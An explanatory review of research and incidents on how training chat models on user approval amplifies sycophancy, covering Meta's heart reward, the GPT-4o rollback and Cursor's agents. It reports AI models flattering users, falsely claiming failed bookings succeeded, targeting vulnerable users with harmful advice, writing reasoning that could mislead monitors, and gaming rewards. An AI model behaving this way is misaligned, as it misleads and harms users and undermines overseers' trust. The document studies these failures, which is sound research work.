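Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also reported 6 to 9% more trust and were 13% more inclined to return. Yet the same responses made them more sure of themselves and less willing to apologize. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

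The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, but this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Penalizing only a gushing tone would therefore probably leave most of the harm in place. Participants also generally didn't seem to notice the flattery, since they often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes similar results elsewhere, in which people trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased.

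The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn to avoid criticism either way. The researchers also asked participants for ratings, so the results cannot show how many would have pressed a thumbs-up button unprompted.

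### What Claude's users approved of

The largest published evidence on unprompted ratings comes from Anthropic's study of rated Claude conversations, about 80% of which had a thumbs-up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues had a language model flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of these, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution, declared a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word, with instructions on when to send them.

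Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. The pattern was the same in every subject area, so it isn't simply because people who ask for personal advice rate generously.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened. When users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the thumbs-up share was still above the baseline. It was substantially lower when users had acted against their own values or taken on judgments that weren't theirs. Users expressed regret in many of these last conversations. For example, some had sent a message that Claude drafted and later wrote "it wasn't me".

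The difference makes sense if people can only mark down a harm they have noticed. A user who now believes in a conspiracy that Claude confirmed thinks she has learned something important. A user who sends a message Claude drafted and sees it go badly knows something went wrong, but her rating reflects this only if she returns to the conversation to say so. If she rates the draft as soon as she reads it, she will usually give it a thumbs-up before she could have any regrets.

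The study doesn't show that the distortion caused the approval. It couldn't measure how the same users would have rated a more careful response to the same message. It also treated each rating as applying to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the part the classifier flagged. Users chose whether to rate, and those who confide in an assistant may be both more exposed to distortion and more generous with approval. The data do show that users didn't penalize these conversations on average, so a reward model trained on the ratings alone would be unlikely to learn to score them low.

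### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward makes a behavior more common. Let $g(x,y)=1$ if a response agrees with a false belief in the prompt, and $g(x,y)=0$ if it doesn't. As before, the optimal policy weights each of the starting model's responses by $w=e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$, so the new rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}[gw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, where the averages are over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old rate, $\mathbb{E}[g]$, gives

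$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[gw]-\mathbb{E}[g]\,\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{r_\theta/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta/\beta}\big]}.$$

If agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the others, the covariance is positive and training makes agreement more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes agreement rarer. The formula holds for any behavior, so $g$ could instead mark responses that contain a joke.

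In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that he thinks it can. Suppose the starting model agrees with him 20% of the time and corrects him the other 80%, and the reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0. With $\beta=1$, the weights are $e=2.72$ for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is $0.2\times0.8\times(2.72-1)=0.275$, the average weight is $0.2\times2.72+0.8\times1=1.34$, and the rate of agreement rises by $0.275/1.34$, or 20 percentage points.

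| Starting rate of agreement | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

A modest bias among users is enough to produce a one-point gap. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, the gap arises when 90% of users approve of the agreeing answer and 77% approve of the correction. Under strong optimization pressure, the policy almost stops giving the correction, even though most people who receive it are happy with it.

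Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident and almost never agrees with the false belief. The second row shows that this protection depends on how strongly training optimizes for the reward. At $\beta=1$, agreement increases by less than two percentage points, but at $\beta=0.1$ the reward overrides the starting model's knowledge.

When the pressure is weak, the condition becomes simpler. For large $\beta$, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, so if a share $p$ of the starting model's responses agree, the rate of agreement changes by about

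$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1-\bar r_0\big),$$

where $\bar r_1$ is the average reward of agreeing responses and $\bar r_0$ that of correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common if its average reward is higher. The paper calls the difference the mean reward gap.

Average scores can mislead when $\beta$ is small, because the exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight. Suppose every agreeing answer still scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear and kind, scores 2. Corrections then average only 0.2. From a starting rate of 20%, agreement rises to 29% at $\beta=1$ and 23% at $\beta=0.5$, but falls to about 0.01% at $\beta=0.1$, where the policy almost always writes the high-scoring kind of correction. Conversely, a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still produce a sycophantic policy if it gives a few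 flattering answers extremely high scores.

The paper traces the mean gap back to people's choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing response, which is different from how often they choose it. Suppose 95% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so absurd that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 57% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.08 because the absurd responses lose so heavily.

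### How often rewards lean toward agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged the assistant's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one.

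They then had a different model answer the same prompts, generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this procedure, called best-of-$N$, the change in agreement is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Only the order of the scores matters here. In the muscle example, an agreeing response always outscores a correction, so the procedure returns a correction only if all $N$ responses are corrections. With four responses, the rate of agreement is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%, and with sixteen it is 97%, however small the gap between the scores.

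The results matched the theory. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others. A public model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The researchers produced the two groups of responses with different instructions, one to support the user and the other to put accuracy first, so the reward models may have favored an encouraging style as well as agreement. They didn't control for length, and the reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. One example prompt in the appendix contains no real misconception, since it asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue. The figure also means that on most prompts the reward already favored correction.

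Other experiments on optimization give mixed results, as expected if whether it increases or decreases sycophancy depends on the reward model and the prompts. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two kinds of sycophancy became less common, but some kinds became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

A newer preference model was nearly neutral toward harmful responses. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They selected among these with a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of harmful responses, so the covariance was close to zero. The preference model favored such responses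 less than the thumbs data would suggest, but training on its scores would do almost nothing to discourage them. The prompts were artificial and the grading model was noisy, so a small effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. For social harmony, Opus instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions and, separately, with instructions that favored the opposite value.

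After 10 training steps, models trained to embrace the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was positive for all 20 values. The effect is modest even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. But it grew throughout training, which is the kind of amplification the theorem describes.

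### When the person who asked is the judge

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might reward agreement with a false claim. A judge may find agreement kinder or more supportive even without sharing the belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. This is always the case for thumbs, hearts and copies.

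Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of people hold a certain misconception. They choose an answer that agrees with it over a correction 80% of the time, while everyone else does so 20% of the time. If randomly chosen judges compare the two answers, the agreeing answer wins $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2$, or 26% of the time. If the judges are the people who stated the misconception in their prompts, it wins 80% of the time. The agreeing answer's Bradley–Terry reward minus the correction's rises from −1.0 to +1.4. Training on the random judges' choices would therefore push the policy to correct these users, while training on the users' own choices would push it to agree with them.

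Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might also strengthen the bias because the user sees only one answer. If that answer agrees with a mistaken user, they see nothing to suggest that it is wrong. A judge comparing it with a correction might find the correction's explanation convincing.

But the person who asks may also want the truth most. Someone planning a diet around the idea that muscle turns into fat has more to gain from a correction than a paid judge does. Programmers who run the code they asked for quickly find out whether it works. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validating responses was stronger when users showed little openness to disagreement, so the bias may depend on the kind of answer the user wanted.

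The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. The crowdworkers in the 2023 misconception test judged answers to someone else's message and mostly chose the corrections. Chatbot Arena voters, who usually judge answers to their own prompts, had by far the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. Both results fit the conjecture, but the data sets also differ in their topics, responses and judging tasks. The *Science* experiments, if anything, point the other way. Sycophancy raised quality ratings less when participants discussed their own conflicts than when they imagined someone else's, though the conflicts and conversations also differed.

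A direct test would have both real users and strangers judge the same responses to the users' prompts. If the users favored agreement more than the strangers did, the difference would measure the bias that comes from judging answers to one's own prompts.

### A penalty for agreement

Developers could also leave the ratings alone and change the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They proved that there is exactly one, and that a developer can obtain it by training on

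$$r_\theta(x,y)-\lambda\,g(x,y),\qquad \lambda=\max\Big(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting responses. In the muscle example, $\lambda$ is exactly 1, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to its starting rate of 20%. Among the agreeing responses, and likewise among the correcting ones, the policy still favors those with higher rewards, so it can go on learning to be clear or concise.

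The penalty only keeps training from increasing the model's agreement with mistaken users. If the starting model agrees with 20% of them, so does the corrected one. Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers propose one value for all prompts. That keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

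They proved these results without training a model on the penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement score from the reward and found that best-of-$N$ then produced less sycophancy. Neither method required collecting more ratings.

The main objection to the penalty is that it needs a program that can detect when a response agrees with the user. Agreement is often implicit, as when an assistant gives detailed advice on a plan without mentioning that it rests on a mistake, and it can be hard to distinguish from neutrality. The program's errors also matter more during training than in an ordinary test, because training rewards the policy for exploiting them.

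Suppose that 15% of the time, the starting model openly agrees with the user that muscle turns into fat. Another 5% of the time, it agrees implicitly by offering tips for keeping muscle from turning into fat, and the detector misses this. It corrects the user the other 80% of the time. Both kinds of agreement score 1 and corrections score 0, but the detector subtracts 1 from open agreement.

| | Starting model | $\beta=0.5$ with the penalty | $\beta=0.1$ with the penalty |
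|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 15% | 11% | 0.01% |
| Undetected agreement | 5% | 28% | 99.9% |
| Correction | 80% | 61% | 0.07% |

At $\beta=0.5$ the penalty still helps, because the user hears what he wants 39% of the time instead of 65%. At $\beta=0.1$ it mostly changes how the policy agrees. The detector's results would suggest a great success, because open agreement falls from 15% to almost nothing.

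The developer must also know when the user is wrong. The penalty applies only to false beliefs, and applying it everywhere would teach the policy to contradict people who are right. Checking the facts is feasible for a question about muscle, but much harder when a user asks whether she treated her sister fairly. The penalty is therefore hardest to apply to personal advice, where the *Science* experiments found that people like being told they are right.

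### Why complete labels don't help

Methods that adjust for missing reactions cannot replace such a detector. Even a perfect adjustment would only remove the difference in how likely users are to react to a response that agrees with them and one that corrects them. The difference in how many users each response satisfies would remain, because these methods are designed to recover user satisfaction.

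Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding over an old argument. A supportive answer would satisfy 85% of people in his position, and one that suggests an apology would satisfy 60%. With log-odds as the reward and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the policy's odds of writing the supportive answer instead of the other by these factors:

| Satisfied users who react | Raw reactions | Perfectly corrected |
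|---|---|---|
| 2% for both answers | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 3% for the supportive answer, 1% for the other | 4.3 | 3.8 |

If supportive answers also draw more reactions, the correction slightly reduces the pressure toward them. If people react equally readily to both answers, the correction increases that pressure, because the missing reactions had narrowed the gap in log-odds. If the reward were the logarithm of the satisfaction rate, the corrected factor would be 1.4 in both rows, so the supportive answer would still receive the higher reward.

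Recovering the missing dislikes has the same effect. If 1,000 people received each answer and everyone reported honestly, the supportive answer would get 150 dislikes and the one that suggests an apology would get 400.

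## What happened when chat models were trained on user approval

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have trained models on their own users' reactions and published accounts of the results. Each company got more of the reactions it wanted, but also unwanted behavior from its models. Researchers have also run a more extreme version of the experiment with simulated users, which they could program to reward bad advice.

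### Meta's hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a message to leave a heart, and they can also press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reward after checking which reaction best predicted whether new users would stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Thumbs-down predicted leaving, but the team did not use it as a reward.

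The correlation suggests that people who like the product leave more hearts. It doesn't show that getting more hearts from the same people would keep them using it, because enjoying the assistant may lead people both to leave hearts and to come back.

The training set held a million responses from live traffic, 100,000 of which had a heart. Hearts were about a hundred times as common in the training data as in the product, where roughly 0.1% of messages get one. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation so far. The reward model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, learned to predict whether the response had a heart.

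Han and colleagues then checked the reward model's forecasts against ten earlier versions of the assistant. They averaged its scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in how often users gave hearts when that version went live. The correlation was 0.95. But Meta had not trained those ten versions to get hearts, so the check could not show whether the scores would stay accurate once a policy was trained to raise them.

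The team knew that the reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so they considered it useful only for tone and style. They also knew that it sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, which people seldom give a heart. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate reward for safety.

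### Three rewards at once

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on three rewards. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, both trained on comparisons by paid annotators, and a third predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 (9% of the total weight) in a "moderate" version and 0.3 (23%) in an "aggressive" one.

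At each step the policy generated four responses to a prompt, and training moved it toward the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. A response to a prompt for the hearts reward model was therefore not scored for helpfulness, and only training on other prompts kept the policy helpful.

Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

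| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version increased the heart rate by 28%, but only from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, it runs from just under 1% to 19%, so the true gain could have been tiny. Even with the aggressive version, more than 998 messages in 1,000 drew no heart, and the test doesn't show what users thought of those messages.

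Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would change only the percentages. The differences between scores are more informative. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points below the baseline, so annotators would be expected to prefer it to the baseline in about 44% of comparisons. The moderate version scored 0.07 points below, which corresponds to 48%.

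Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at the lower weight and did not rise further at the higher one. The team found that the rewards for hearts and helpfulness generally aligned, while those for hearts and safety diverged.

### Why the policy learned to say goodbye

Users often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation, and the policy learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. In another, a user sent several messages of gibberish, and the aggressive version answered each with a new goodbye. Such repetition was most common when the prompt was unclear.

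In the logs, a goodbye would usually have come after a pleased user signaled that she was leaving. The reward model was given the earlier conversation as well as the response, so it could in principle have learned that a goodbye belongs only at the end. But if the old assistant said goodbye in under 1% of its messages, and mostly at the right moment, the logs contained few misplaced goodbyes to learn from.

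Even the few misplaced goodbyes carried almost no penalty. A user annoyed by a premature goodbye leaves no heart, but 999 in 1,000 messages of any kind get no heart either. Replacing an ordinary answer with a goodbye therefore loses only a 0.1% chance of a heart. If one in 500 misplaced goodbyes gets a heart, they get more hearts on average than ordinary answers.

The goodbyes, the experiment's best-known result, probably account for little of the gain. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that had stayed true as their share grew from 0.72% to 2.8%, the overall heart rate would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

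Some of the gain may also be an artifact of counting hearts per message. Suppose users leave 100 hearts across 10,000 conversations of ten messages each, a rate of 0.1%. If the assistant says goodbye earlier and each conversation is two messages shorter, the same 100 hearts are spread over 80,000 messages, and the rate rises by 25% to 0.125%. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness. If the two rewards are just weighted, a higher score for hearts can make up for a lower score for helpfulness. Under a minimum helpfulness score, a warm goodbye to someone who has just said hello would earn no reward for hearts. They left this for future work and instead limited the damage by trying several weights for hearts and choosing a low one.

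### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring an earlier version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

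The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

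OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes, not only the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have played a part. It also defended that reward as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so the April change may have been more about how much weight they got than about whether they were used.

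OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. To see how such changes could still favor flattery when combined, suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points toward the flattering one. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. If $\beta=0.1$, training with two changes multiplies the policy's odds of giving the candid answer instead of the flattering one by about 7, while training with all three divides them by about 7.

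### Why the tests did not stop it

The combined update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

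The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward did. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up through flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. Meta's live test had the same limitation, and its researchers found the goodbyes only by reading the responses.

According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, the company tested several candidate versions and chose one known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but the company chose it because of its performance figures.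 When the company's teams later examined how they had made HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The public reacted very differently from the users in the trial. OpenAI's most vocal users complained at once about unearned flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. People who compare replies online can see that the chatbot flatters everyone, which is hard to notice in a trial where each user sees one pleasant reply at a time. Many users who did not complain may have continued to enjoy the flattery.

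The rollback did not remove the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March called GG, which had gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

### What OpenAI did with user signals next

The thumbs were only one of the user signals in GPT-4o's training. The fullest account of the others is Schechner, Jin and Hagey's Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization".

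Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user approval signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. One person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

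OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and many users objected to its colder tone. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

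In December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and cited the top spot on LM Arena as an example of where the company should be. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can become warmer without becoming overly agreeable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those models let users set the tone, which may satisfy some of the demand for warmth without a reward that makes every answer warmer.

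The episode has also reached the courts. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. The complaints allege intent, while OpenAI describes a misjudged update. The reporting shows that a company can end up with a flattering model simply by choosing whichever version its users like best.

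### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what would happen if a model was repeatedly trained on user ratings. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and especially good and bad conversations were labeled thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these labels with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization and used the result in the next round.

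The researchers chose four settings in which approval and good advice come apart.

| Setting | What the simulated users liked | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked, though the booking tool had failed out of their sight | To claim success, talk them out of the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
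| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | The pleasant experience they had if they went ahead | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although in most settings the starting model almost never behaved badly. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

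Language models played the users, and in the first experiments all of them rewarded bad behavior, so a skeptic could say that the researchers got what they had programmed. Williams and colleagues themselves call the setting with risky first steps unrealistic. The booking example needs fewer assumptions, because any customer who can't see the booking system may thank an assistant for a booking that doesn't exist. Two years later, Kongsilp found the same pattern in simulated customer service.

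In a second experiment on therapy-style conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. The model learned to encourage the 2%'s harmful wishes and give the others appropriate advice. It did so even when the vulnerable users' descriptions didn't describe them as gullible.

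Under the usual training objective, the best policy for each prompt depends only on the rewards for responses to that prompt. If the prompt reveals that the user is one of the 2%, the reactions of the other 98% don't affect the best policy for that prompt. The rarity of these users only means that the model needs more data to learn the difference. The researchers used a different algorithm, but it creates the same incentive to treat distinguishable users differently.

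Targeting of vulnerable users is hard to find by sampling conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behavior often scored about the same as the original model, and models trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

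Williams and colleagues also let some of their models write out private reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It could easily have reassured a developer who was monitoring it for signs of bad intent.

### Safeguards that partly backfired

The first safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy-style conversations, even when as much as 75% of the data was safety data. But it improved the models' scores on publicly available safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

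The second approach was to have GPT-4o mini read each conversation and remove those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. This often helped. None of the versions tried, which included a five-point harm scale and using the rejected conversations as negative examples, was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. The filter missed this because a remark about the weather looks harmless.

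The filter recognized most of the harmful conversations in therapy-style talk and political questions, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that got through. A filter removes examples above some level of harm, but if the somewhat harmful examples below that level get better ratings than the harmless ones, training on the remaining data still rewards harmful behavior.

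Later work suggests that the harmful signal can be even harder to locate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model that became significantly more sycophantic during training on preference pairs. A language model judge found little sign of sycophancy in the pairs. Filtering out 30,000 of them with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, reduced sycophancy only slightly compared with baseline methods. Although these pairs were not user reactions, the result suggests that removing the flattering examples from a feedback log may not be enough to clean it.

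Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about whether answers and code were correct. In Anthropic's later study of rated Claude conversations, those that could distort a user's beliefs or actions got more approval than average. This supports part of Williams and colleagues' premise, but it doesn't show a model singling out the users who reward it. OpenAI's experience also confirms that real users can reward flattery, but its updated model flattered people generally, which is why the problem was noticed so quickly.

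### Coding assistants and the option of doing nothing

Cursor's code completion model, Tab, receives a reward for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, a smaller penalty for one that she doesn't accept, and nothing when it makes no suggestion. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones. Jackson and colleagues contrast this with GitHub Copilot's older approach, in which a separate small model scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and blocked those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

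The training method needs reactions to the current model, because an older version may have made suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step.

Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and its acceptance rate rose 28%, as mentioned earlier, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79\times1.28=1.01$). If they had been accepting 25 out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79 and ignore 54 instead of 75. Tab therefore improved by distracting programmers less, but we can't tell from these figures how often it showed nothing when a suggestion would have been welcome, because showing nothing always gets a reward of 0.

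Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks and learns from a wider range of reactions. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens of interactions, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model and test it before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages and delays fell by 10.3%.

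Composer also found two ways to avoid negative rewards, which were to issue the deliberately invalid commands described earlier and to ask questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose an edit the user keeps earns 1, an edit she rejects earns −1, and a question earns 0. Asking then has a higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than an even chance of being kept.

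This is almost the same reward that worked for Tab. A programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing and loses little, so it is right not to penalize silence. But a programmer who asks for a change and gets a question has to stop and answer it. Some questions are worth asking, but Cursor's reward never began to discourage them, and without a correction the agent would have made far fewer edits. The developers noticed the decline in edits while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

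Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get something done. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model by definition. The argument depends on that condition. A programmer often finds out within minutes whether code runs, so an edit she keeps is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction to a kind message. But she may keep code with a security flaw she hasn't noticed. The company expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

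Replacing users with automatic checks doesn't prevent this kind of gaming. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on many artificial tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a deleted feature and was rewarded for passing tests. This led to unexpected reward hacking.

### Sorting the causes

We can ask whether each failure would have happened if every dissatisfied user had said so, and whether gentler training would have prevented it. The answers below are judgments, because only Cursor's fix for invalid commands directly tested adding the missing negative examples.

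| Failure | If every dislike were recorded | With less optimization pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor: invalid commands | Fixed | Probably slower to develop |
| Cursor: needless questions | Probably much rarer | Probably slower to develop |
| Meta: misplaced goodbyes | Probably much rarer | Milder, but still present |
| Meta: low scores for valid refusals | The same or worse | Less effect on the policy |
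| GPT-4o: flattery | Probably still present | Probably milder |
| Simulated users: false bookings | Still present | Slower to develop |

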